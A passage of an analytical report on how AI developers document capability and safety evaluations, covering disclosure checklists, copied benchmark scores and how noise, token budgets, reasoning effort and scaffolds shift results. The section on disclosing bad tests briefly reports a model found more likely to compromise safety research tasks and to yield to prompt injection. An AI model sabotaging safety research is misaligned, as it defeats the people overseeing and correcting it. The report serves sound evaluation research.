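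The third gap, that no company fully described its elicitation, is the most serious for anyone who wants to repeat a test. STREAM covers elicitation with a single criterion, so five of the eleven replication details (the prompt, reasoning effort, sampling settings, token and time limits, and scaffold and tools) share one point. A company that met every other criterion would score 22 out of 23, but outsiders still could not repeat its tests. A STREAM score is a better guide to whether readers can interpret a result than to whether they can reproduce it. STREAM also has no separate criterion for contamination.

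Reed and colleagues chose a small sample of companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to grade. This excluded companies that had published almost nothing, so the average across the industry was probably worse.

### An improvement that the virology test missed

The Virology Capabilities Test tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. Someone tracking the models' abilities would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving such problems.

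SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. In SecureBio's tests using this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The harder format can make a small improvement in a model's judgment easier to see. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability $q^5$, so if $q$ rises from 0.81 to 0.85, the score rises from 35% to 44%. In the easier format, the model needs to recognize only one correct statement, and it can often do that without understanding the others, so a small improvement may hardly change its score.

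Reed and colleagues suggest that both models had reached the highest level the easier format could measure. A ceiling at 59% would be surprisingly low, and chance may partly explain the equal scores. OpenAI later used 350 virology questions to test GPT-5.5. If the set for o3 was about as large, each score of 59% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the models could score the same even if their true accuracy differed by several points. The nine-point gap in the harder format would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

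OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the second comparison itself, so the format was not the only thing that changed. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to give both models the same questions in both formats with the same settings. The format probably explains most of the discrepancy, since the two sets of questions were similar, but this comparison can't prove it.

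OpenAI did little wrong here. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI made the opposite change, replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and explained this clearly. But for the virology test, OpenAI did not warn in the report that the easier format might not separate strong models from each other.

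### Reports since then

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, and seven outside experts gave the grades.

One indicator is how clearly a company explains its elicitation in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described giving their models scaffolds with tools, and either extra computation or repeated attempts. The institute found only one elicitation method, testing without safeguards, in xAI's card for Grok 4.1, and it found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

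Some of the details would help someone repeat the tests. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge in a hacking set and reported how often GPT-5.5 would succeed within 12. On a hacking benchmark called Cybench, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten trials per challenge and reported the success rate for a single attempt. Meta let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers per challenge on the same benchmark and reported results for one to 30 attempts. A model that can keep guessing will solve more challenges, so readers need this information to compare Meta's figures with Anthropic's.

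The index gives no separate grade for elicitation. The experts grade each company's risk assessment as a whole, using six indicators that also include outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, although they disclosed different things. The institute's notes on each company are more useful than the grades for learning how the companies ran their tests.

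The credit Google receives again depends on the rules of the review. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details, so the institute counted the elicitation methods in that report. Google would have received no credit for them under STREAM's single-document rule. The institute's approach is fairer to a company that publishes its methods once and refers to them later, but readers have to assume that Google tested both models in the same way.

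Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. The Future of Life Institute's evidence from late 2025 and mid-2026 supports this for Meta. The company disclosed no methods for its tests of Llama 4 on biological and chemical weapons, but its report on Muse Spark describes the computing setup, the tools and the versions it tested. xAI's reports became less detailed over the same period. Its card for Grok 4 named the software used for hacking tests, but for Grok 4.1 the institute found only a comparison with other models' scores. The much longer card for Grok 4.6 came out in August, after the index.

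Reports on biological evaluations, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to improve, also still have gaps. In August 2026, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, described the plans of a working group on these evaluations. One of the group's concerns is that companies don't always report the reasoning effort they used.

### Larger samples and broader checklists

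*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some from developers and others from outside testers such as the UK's AI Safety Institute. It scores nine components from 0 to 2, where 1 means minimal information and 2 means comprehensive. Three are general: the reasons for the testers' choices, their assumptions and the limitations of their work. The other six are who did the testing, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

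All 20 reports gave some information about how the testers worked, but only three described it comprehensively. Thirteen gave no information about access and resources, which include computing power, time and whether safeguards were on. Seventeen gave none about how the testers were chosen or paid. The average score across all nine components was 0.86 out of 2.

Google DeepMind published four of the 20 reports. Their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, and the Gemini 1.5 paper's 1.44 was the highest of all. A company's past reports are therefore a poor guide to how thorough its next one will be. Mistral's report and DeepSeek's R1 report tied for the lowest average, at 0.22.

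The survey covers almost seven times as many reports as Reed and colleagues did, but in less depth. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored 1 on how the testers worked. Some of those 17 may contain nearly everything an outsider needs and others very little, but a three-point scale can't show the difference.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is broader still. It scores companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their products. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies usually disclosed their evaluation results, but gave limited information about their methods and limited means of reproducing the results.

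The 18-point drop exaggerates the change in companies' behavior. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points.

The finding about methods is more useful here than the total. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) includes o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the same models that Reed and colleagues studied. Two teams with very different checklists and different evidence therefore found the same weakness. OpenAI and Google submitted their own transparency reports to Stanford, while the Stanford team prepared one for Anthropic, so OpenAI and Google could have earned points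 for information that their model reports left out.

### Good disclosure of bad tests

These checklists mostly reward companies for describing a test, regardless of its quality. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company can meet their standard with "highly flawed" evaluations. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, testers who admit that nobody reviewed their work and explain why get full marks for that component.

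This choice makes sense because only a virologist can judge whether a virology test is good, while many more people can check whether a report gives the number of questions. Once a company has described its test, experts can find the flaws themselves. But a high score shows only that experts have enough information to look for flaws, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to decide whether a model is safe.

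A company can also disclose an unwelcome result in a way that makes readers unlikely to notice it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for this, among other things. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had already shut down both models because of a US export-control order, so Simula reviewed the card without testing the models.

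Anthropic's card included a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 also resisted prompt injection less well and handled self-harm risk worse. Simula's researchers write that Anthropic reported these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They consider this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

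A company could meet STREAM's criteria on connecting its conclusions to its evidence and still put its worst results where few people will read them. Simula's criticism depends on a judgment about emphasis, and other readers might find Anthropic's wording fair. Simula's summary also gives only a ratio, "seven times", which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or one from 10% to 70%. Simula also says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines.

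Simula also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, which the company could publish. Others depend on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them even if the card got a perfect score on a disclosure checklist.

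Anthropic disclosed more about contamination in this card than OpenAI or Google did in theirs, but it left out some details that its earlier cards had included. A checklist applied to only one card per company would have shown Anthropic's lead over its competitors but not this decline.

Simula's last complaint is about a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notifying users. This is probably the safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI that Anthropic mentions in the card's changelog. Anthropic changed it to send such requests to an Opus model. Before that change, an outsider running a benchmark of AI research tasks could have measured a deliberately weakened model and concluded that Anthropic's published score was too high.

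### The argument over secrecy

Concerns about safety and commercial secrecy are most justified for example questions and full descriptions of elicitation, two of the criteria that all three 2025 reports failed. For instance, describing the prompts that worked best might teach people how to get dangerous answers out of a model.

STREAM handles example questions by blacking out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question that asks for a way to enhance a property of a pathogen, with the names of both removed. A reader can still see that the model has to name genetic targets, give detailed laboratory procedures and explain how to check the result. A note gives the question's difficulty as about average for the test. This much detail would have cleared up most of the uncertainty about Anthropic's 33 questions.

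Reed and colleagues note that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test. The company could also stop counting that question in its scores, which would remove the problem with almost no downside.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, takes much the same position. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that reports include one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. OpenAI had already published redacted questions from a biological test in 2024, so this is possible. The document also recommends full disclosure of methods when a company uses a public benchmark.

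Elicitation is harder to redact, because the exact wording of a prompt may be what matters. STREAM gives a company that withholds these details the same credit as if it had published them, provided an independent body has seen them and publicly confirms that the testing followed good practice.

This gives readers a reason to trust the result, but it doesn't let them repeat the test. A company could get full marks for elicitation even if only its own staff and one outside body knew the prompts. That secrecy seems reasonable for weapons tests, since publishing the prompts may give people instructions for misuse, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary coding benchmark.

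The arrangement also needs outsiders to review the companies' tests. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of safety evaluations, in which outside experts check the accuracy and quality of a company's own testing, and found no mention of one for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Several companies let outsiders run their own tests before a release, but those outsiders don't necessarily check the company's work.

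Many of the omitted details aren't secret. Reed and colleagues point out that companies could fill some gaps by copying a few facts from a benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions. The expert scores missing from Google's chart were already public when the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out.

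## Counts of missing details across published results

Expert reviewers can read only a few dozen reports closely, but developers, leaderboards and researchers have published hundreds of thousands of test results. To look for missing details on that scale, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler check and a database. By June 4, 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

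### How the project flags missing settings

The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that accepts incomplete records. Some entries come from the logs of widely used test code, some from software that copies scores off leaderboards, and some from volunteers. Sources write the same model's name in different ways, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so a matching program groups the variants.

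The project mostly counts combinations of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric. For example, a record of GPT-4o on HELM Capabilities, a collection of tests, yields five benchmark scores and an average.

For each combination, the software looks for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) and the token limit. For tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, it also looks for details such as the plan and limits of the test. It flags the combination if any of these details is missing.

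Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) were flagged for missing details. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits, so all of them would have been flagged even if they had included the token limit and temperature.

This check covers only the two basic settings, which are a small part of the list of replication details, so a result can pass even if its prompt, grader and number of runs are missing. A result also fails if its developer published the settings but nobody copied them into the database.

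### What a blank field means

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting is worst when developers publish their own scores. They compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the database had both first-party and third-party results. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for third parties. Both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks, so a different choice of tests can't explain the gap.

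The way the results reached the database may explain part of this difference. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists the organizations that had supplied the database's roughly 228,000 runs by May. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list, and Google DeepMind supplied only 108 runs. Most of these companies' own scores must therefore have come through other websites or papers, which may have copied the scores without the settings. Third parties often use test code that logs settings automatically, so their results are more likely to include them.

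The zero probably understates what companies disclose, since Google, for example, publishes its sampling settings. But the database is probably not the only cause of the gap, because SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 omits both basic settings.

Some missing details are harmless. Outside users cannot set the temperature on several of OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5, so they have no choice of temperature to report. The June check made no exception for these models and flagged 202 of the 213 results for GPT-5.

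The project has since changed its rules, and its website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now flags 78% of 134,652 combinations, down from 96.5%. According to the Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the new check covers eight items, including the test code and its version, the task subset and the number of attempts. Each item is easier to satisfy than before because any one of several related fields is enough, so the drop doesn't show that reporting has improved.

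The new rules also create an incentive to leave out the agent setup. If a record names the scaffold used in an agent test, the software also checks for the number of attempts and how the scaffold handled long contexts, and flags either one if it is missing. A record that never mentions an agent setup is not checked for either. The eight items still do not include the prompt or the grader.

Another of the June figures, a median documentation score of 10.7%, is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects how many benchmarks lacked a summary card. Reuel and colleagues scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, so the median equals three fields. Many of the fields come from summary cards that a separate program generates from a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored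 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper would still score about 11% if the program had not yet processed it.

### Results from only one party

Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party is usually an outsider rather than the developer, since 92% of the combinations on the current website are third-party results.

Many of the models are also ones that few people would think to test twice. By May, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and ran a leaderboard for them, had supplied 27,444 runs, equal to 4,574 models tested on each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Many of those models were variants that individual users had made. Well-known models get far more attention. Nineteen organizations had reported results for GPT-5, and 87% of those results came from third parties.

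The type of benchmark matters more. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, against 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The lack of outside results is a bigger problem for agent tests because they have the most settings to get wrong. The safety figure probably understates how often developers are the only source. Companies run many of their safety tests on private prompts, as OpenAI does, and these tests are unlikely to appear in a database built largely from public benchmarks.

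Reuel and colleagues wrongly name FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a benchmark on which only GPT-5's developer had reported results for the model. Epoch AI, the research organization that made FrontierMath, had published results from its own runs months earlier. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% at medium reasoning effort and 27% at high effort on the private problems in the benchmark's main set. With ten times the usual token budget, the model scored 29% at medium effort.

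The post also includes details that the database lacks. The usual budget was 100,000 tokens, and GPT-5 exceeded it on 3% of the problems. The author meant to use high effort for a set of 32 runs, but a bug in Epoch AI's software set it to medium. Epoch AI is not on the May list of organizations that supplied results, which probably explains the database's mistake. In this database, "first-party only" means that nobody has added an outside result yet.

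However, Epoch AI is not a fully independent tester of OpenAI's models. It discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5, solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. There is no sign that access helped, but eight solved problems are too few to be sure.

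### Two figures for disagreement

When several parties test the same model, their scores sometimes conflict. Reuel and colleagues count a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. They report disagreement rates of 7.2% and 51.9% and describe them as equivalent, although the two rates have different units and denominators.

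| Rate | What it counts | Total | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from more than one party | About 900 | About 65 |
| 51.9% | Groups of scores from more than one organization for the same model, benchmark and metric | 181 | 94 |

The 900 pairs are the 1.8% of all pairs that have more than one source. A pair counts as a disagreement if its scores conflict on any metric, so one pair can contain several of the 94 conflicting groups.

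The large difference between the rates probably comes from pairs without a shared metric. Even if each of the 181 groups belonged to a different pair, more than 700 of the 900 pairs would have no metric on which two organizations had both given a score. These pairs can't show a disagreement but still count toward the total, which lowers the rate to 7.2%. One reason they lack a shared metric is that sources name their metrics differently. For example, HELM calls its metric for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, "COT correct", and the database keeps it separate from "accuracy".

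The 51.9% figure is the better measure of how often comparable scores conflict, but it covers only 181 groups out of more than 50,000 combinations. It also doesn't account for random variation. If two parties run the same model with identical settings on a 30-question test, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, their scores will differ by more than five points over 60% of the time. On a 5,000-question test, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance, but a real difference of four points would go unflagged. Groups with more sources are also more likely to be flagged, because the gap between the highest and lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be wider than the gap between two.

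Some of the disagreements may come from mismatched names. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand, the matching program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the program treats two benchmarks as one, it can create a false conflict. It can also hide a real conflict by splitting one benchmark into two.

The paper's most dramatic example could be an error of this kind. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models, the largest of which has about 90 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

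Chance can't explain every large gap either. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Random variation on 500 questions is only a percentage point or two, so the organizations almost certainly used different settings, versions of the model or graders. A reader can't tell which of these differed without knowing the settings.

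### Copied scores in 40 technical reports

A database can show that two published scores conflict, but finding out where the numbers in a developer's comparison table came from requires reading the report. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the sources of such numbers in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The reports were drawn at random from 64 linked from a popular software library in November 2026, and the oldest date from 2020.

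In eight of the 40 reports, the developer reran all the comparison models under one setup. In 22, the developer copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. For the remaining ten, it is unclear from the coding whether the developer copied any. Eight reports, not all of them among the first eight, included an evaluation by a third party.

Language models coded the reports, and no human has checked their work yet. Two models from different companies read every report and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script looked for in the text. They agreed on copied scores for 82% of the reports, and a third model settled the rest. The counts could easily be off by a few. The sample also leaves out 80 model designs for which the library links no paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Türkoğlu considers these designs the least documented.

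Copying a rival's score is sometimes unavoidable, since a developer may have no way to run the rival's model. But it makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose a developer shows its model five worked examples before each question and reports a score of 82%. It then copies a rival's score of 79%, which was measured without examples. The three-point lead may come from the model, the examples or both.

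The effect can be much larger than three points. Batzner and colleagues describe how LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU because the test code differed. A developer whose new model scored 55 could have shown it beating or losing to LLaMA 65B, depending on which published score the developer used.

Copying can also make one measurement look like several. If four companies reprint a developer's score in their own tables, a reader may see five sources that agree, though only one party ran the test. A database could likewise list the reprinted scores as third-party results. The project relies on a label in each record to identify who ran the test, so one wrong label would make a developer's claim look like outside confirmation.

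A developer can remove the difference in setup by rerunning every model itself, as the French company Mistral AI did for Mistral 7B, although it may still choose a setup that suits its own model. A developer that can't rerun every model can at least mark which scores it copied and from where, as Türkoğlu recommends, which takes almost no effort.

### Whether open weights make up for thin reporting

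An outsider with a copy of the weights can fix several of the problems in these reports. They can rerun a copied comparison under one setup and choose the temperature and token limit themselves. The developer can't replace that copy with a newer version or put a filter in front of it. Missing details may not matter much to an outsider who wants to compare two open models under known conditions and can afford the computing power.

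An outsider who has the weights still needs the prompt, the tools, the task subset and the grader to repeat the developer's own score. The outsider also can't tell from the weights whether the test questions were in the training data. Only two of the 40 reports described the mixture of training data fully enough to rebuild it. Türkoğlu calls that count the least certain in the study.

A missing detail can matter a lot even when a model's weights are public, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At medium effort, the model scored 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the tools or the scaffold in its paper, and that nobody had independently reproduced the model's scores with tools.

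That paper used the open weights to work out what the tools were. When given tasks with no mention of tools, the model still tried to call some, with high statistical confidence, and the paper concluded that it had learned to use them in training. This would have been harder with a closed model behind filters, and unnecessary if OpenAI's paper had included a short list of the tools.

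## Experiments on how test settings change a score

Researchers can trace a gap like the one between GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 by changing one setting at a time. These experiments also suggest which omissions from a model report matter most. But scores vary even between identical runs, so researchers can attribute a difference to a setting only if it is larger than that usual variation.

### How much scores vary by chance

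Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, and a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. Its score on that question, 0 or 1, has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for questions that the model always or never gets right, and highest, at 0.25, for questions it gets right half the time. If the answers are independent of each other, the mean score over $K$ runs has a run-to-run variance of

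$$\frac{1}{n^2K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose a model takes a test of 198 questions. It always gets 150 right, gets 28 right half the time and never gets the other 20 right. Its expected score is 164 out of 198, or 82.8%. Only the 28 uncertain questions add variance, so the variance of the score on one run is 28 × 0.25 / 198². The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 1.3 percentage points.

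Suppose the developer publishes the average of 16 runs, and an outsider does one run with the same settings. The variances of the two scores add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √(1 + 1/16), or about 1.4 points. In 95% of cases, the scores should differ by less than about 2.7 points. A larger gap suggests that the setups differed.

A common alternative is the binomial standard error, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the score. For one run of this test, it is also 2.7 points, but that is a standard error, not a 95% limit. An outsider who applied it to both scores would attribute any gap up to 7.4 points to chance. That would include a rerun five points below the published score, although identical settings would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand attempts.

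The binomial error is the wrong measure here because it includes chance variation in which questions are on the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's changing answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. In the invented case, data noise makes up three-quarters of the binomial variance. When both sides use the same questions, data noise affects both scores equally and cancels out. The binomial error is appropriate for estimating how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind.

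An outsider can't calculate the run-to-run variance from a single percentage, because the variance depends on which questions the model is unsure about. They need several runs of their own or question-level results from the developer. Without either, they can use the binomial error as an upper limit, because independent answers to the same questions can't vary more than that from run to run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.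 The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for that score, twice the measured value.

Testing on the same questions also helps when comparing two models. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and the evaluator compares only their total scores from one run, the gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

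Extra runs are expensive, but evaluators don't need to repeat every question the same number of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in tests the program cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores.

### Memory and processing power

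When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores didn't match those on the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the two systems enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes.

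Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource configurations, ranging from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Without limits, the success rate was six percentage points higher than under strict enforcement, and the infrastructure failure rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Most of the gain came from methods that only worked with the extra memory, not from preventing crashes. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure failures to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Removing the limit cut failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four points.

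A resource limit can change which of two models looks better. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard data tools. Under tight limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

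Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until the test setups are documented and match. The advice is sensible, but three points is not a safe threshold for every test. The figure comes mainly from Claude models on one benchmark, and Bjarnason and colleagues found larger gaps between runs with identical setups.

The list of eleven replication details does not include memory or processing power, so a model report could state every item and still omit settings that can change an agent test score by several points. Some outside testers already record this hardware information. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, documents its hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* for this reason.

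### Token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much the token budget affects scores. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
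| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even 8.3 points may overstate the benefit to an ordinary user, who can't always tell which of several answers is right.

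AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, appears to show a much larger effect on software tasks. It reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two findings are compatible because they start from different budgets. Published Terminal-Bench tests use about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. Not disclosing the token limit therefore matters most when the limit was low.

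The case for larger token budgets is strongest in hacking tests, where low budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already found that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. One of its tests is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

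AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rises from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so a fixed low budget also understates progress between generations. For models from the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

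These results matter for safety decisions because a developer that tests a model on a small budget could miss a dangerous ability that an attacker who spent more would find.

### Reasoning effort and temperature

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, describes the largest effect of a single setting. Raising the reasoning effort alone lifted the model's score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, barely changed. DeepSeek reports that more effort did not lower the score on any of eight reasoning benchmarks.

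Tests of other models have found that changing the effort level sometimes changes the score. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort on 200 questions, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0% on the same questions. Both changes are larger than binomial error alone would be expected to produce, so an outsider who repeats a test and guesses the effort level could get a score that is too high or too low.

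Other drops in score at higher effort are probably noise. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can debug neural networks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 23% and 29% at four effort levels. But two runs with the same settings at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, a bigger gap than between any two effort levels. In the same test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at the highest. Showing that medium effort was really worse would take more runs.

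Higher effort can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) counted a run on SWE-Bench Pro as a failure if it cost more than $5, even if it solved the task. More effort makes a run more likely to exceed such a limit.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work for businesses, found that Kimi K3 scored 10.1 points higher at high effort than at low, and another 5.8 points higher at extra-high. But effort levels with different names can be the same setting. Kimi K3 runs "medium" as "high", and Gemini 3.8 Flash runs "extra-high" as "high", so two testers could report different levels and have used the same one.

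The effect of temperature also varies between models. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0 for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, its average score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Devstral-2 scored almost the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0 in the first scaffold.

The scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. But the computers that run it round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and one different token can change the rest of a long task. An outsider who chose temperature 0 to make DeepSWE-preview's results repeatable would have lowered its score by up to 15 points without making the results stable. Miller also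 advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior.

### Scaffolds

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. In a newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard, researchers at Epoch AI call the scaffold the biggest influence on performance in agent tests. Switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

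Most comparisons of this kind use one run of each combination, so part of the gap may be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used repeated runs to test seven models in three popular scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

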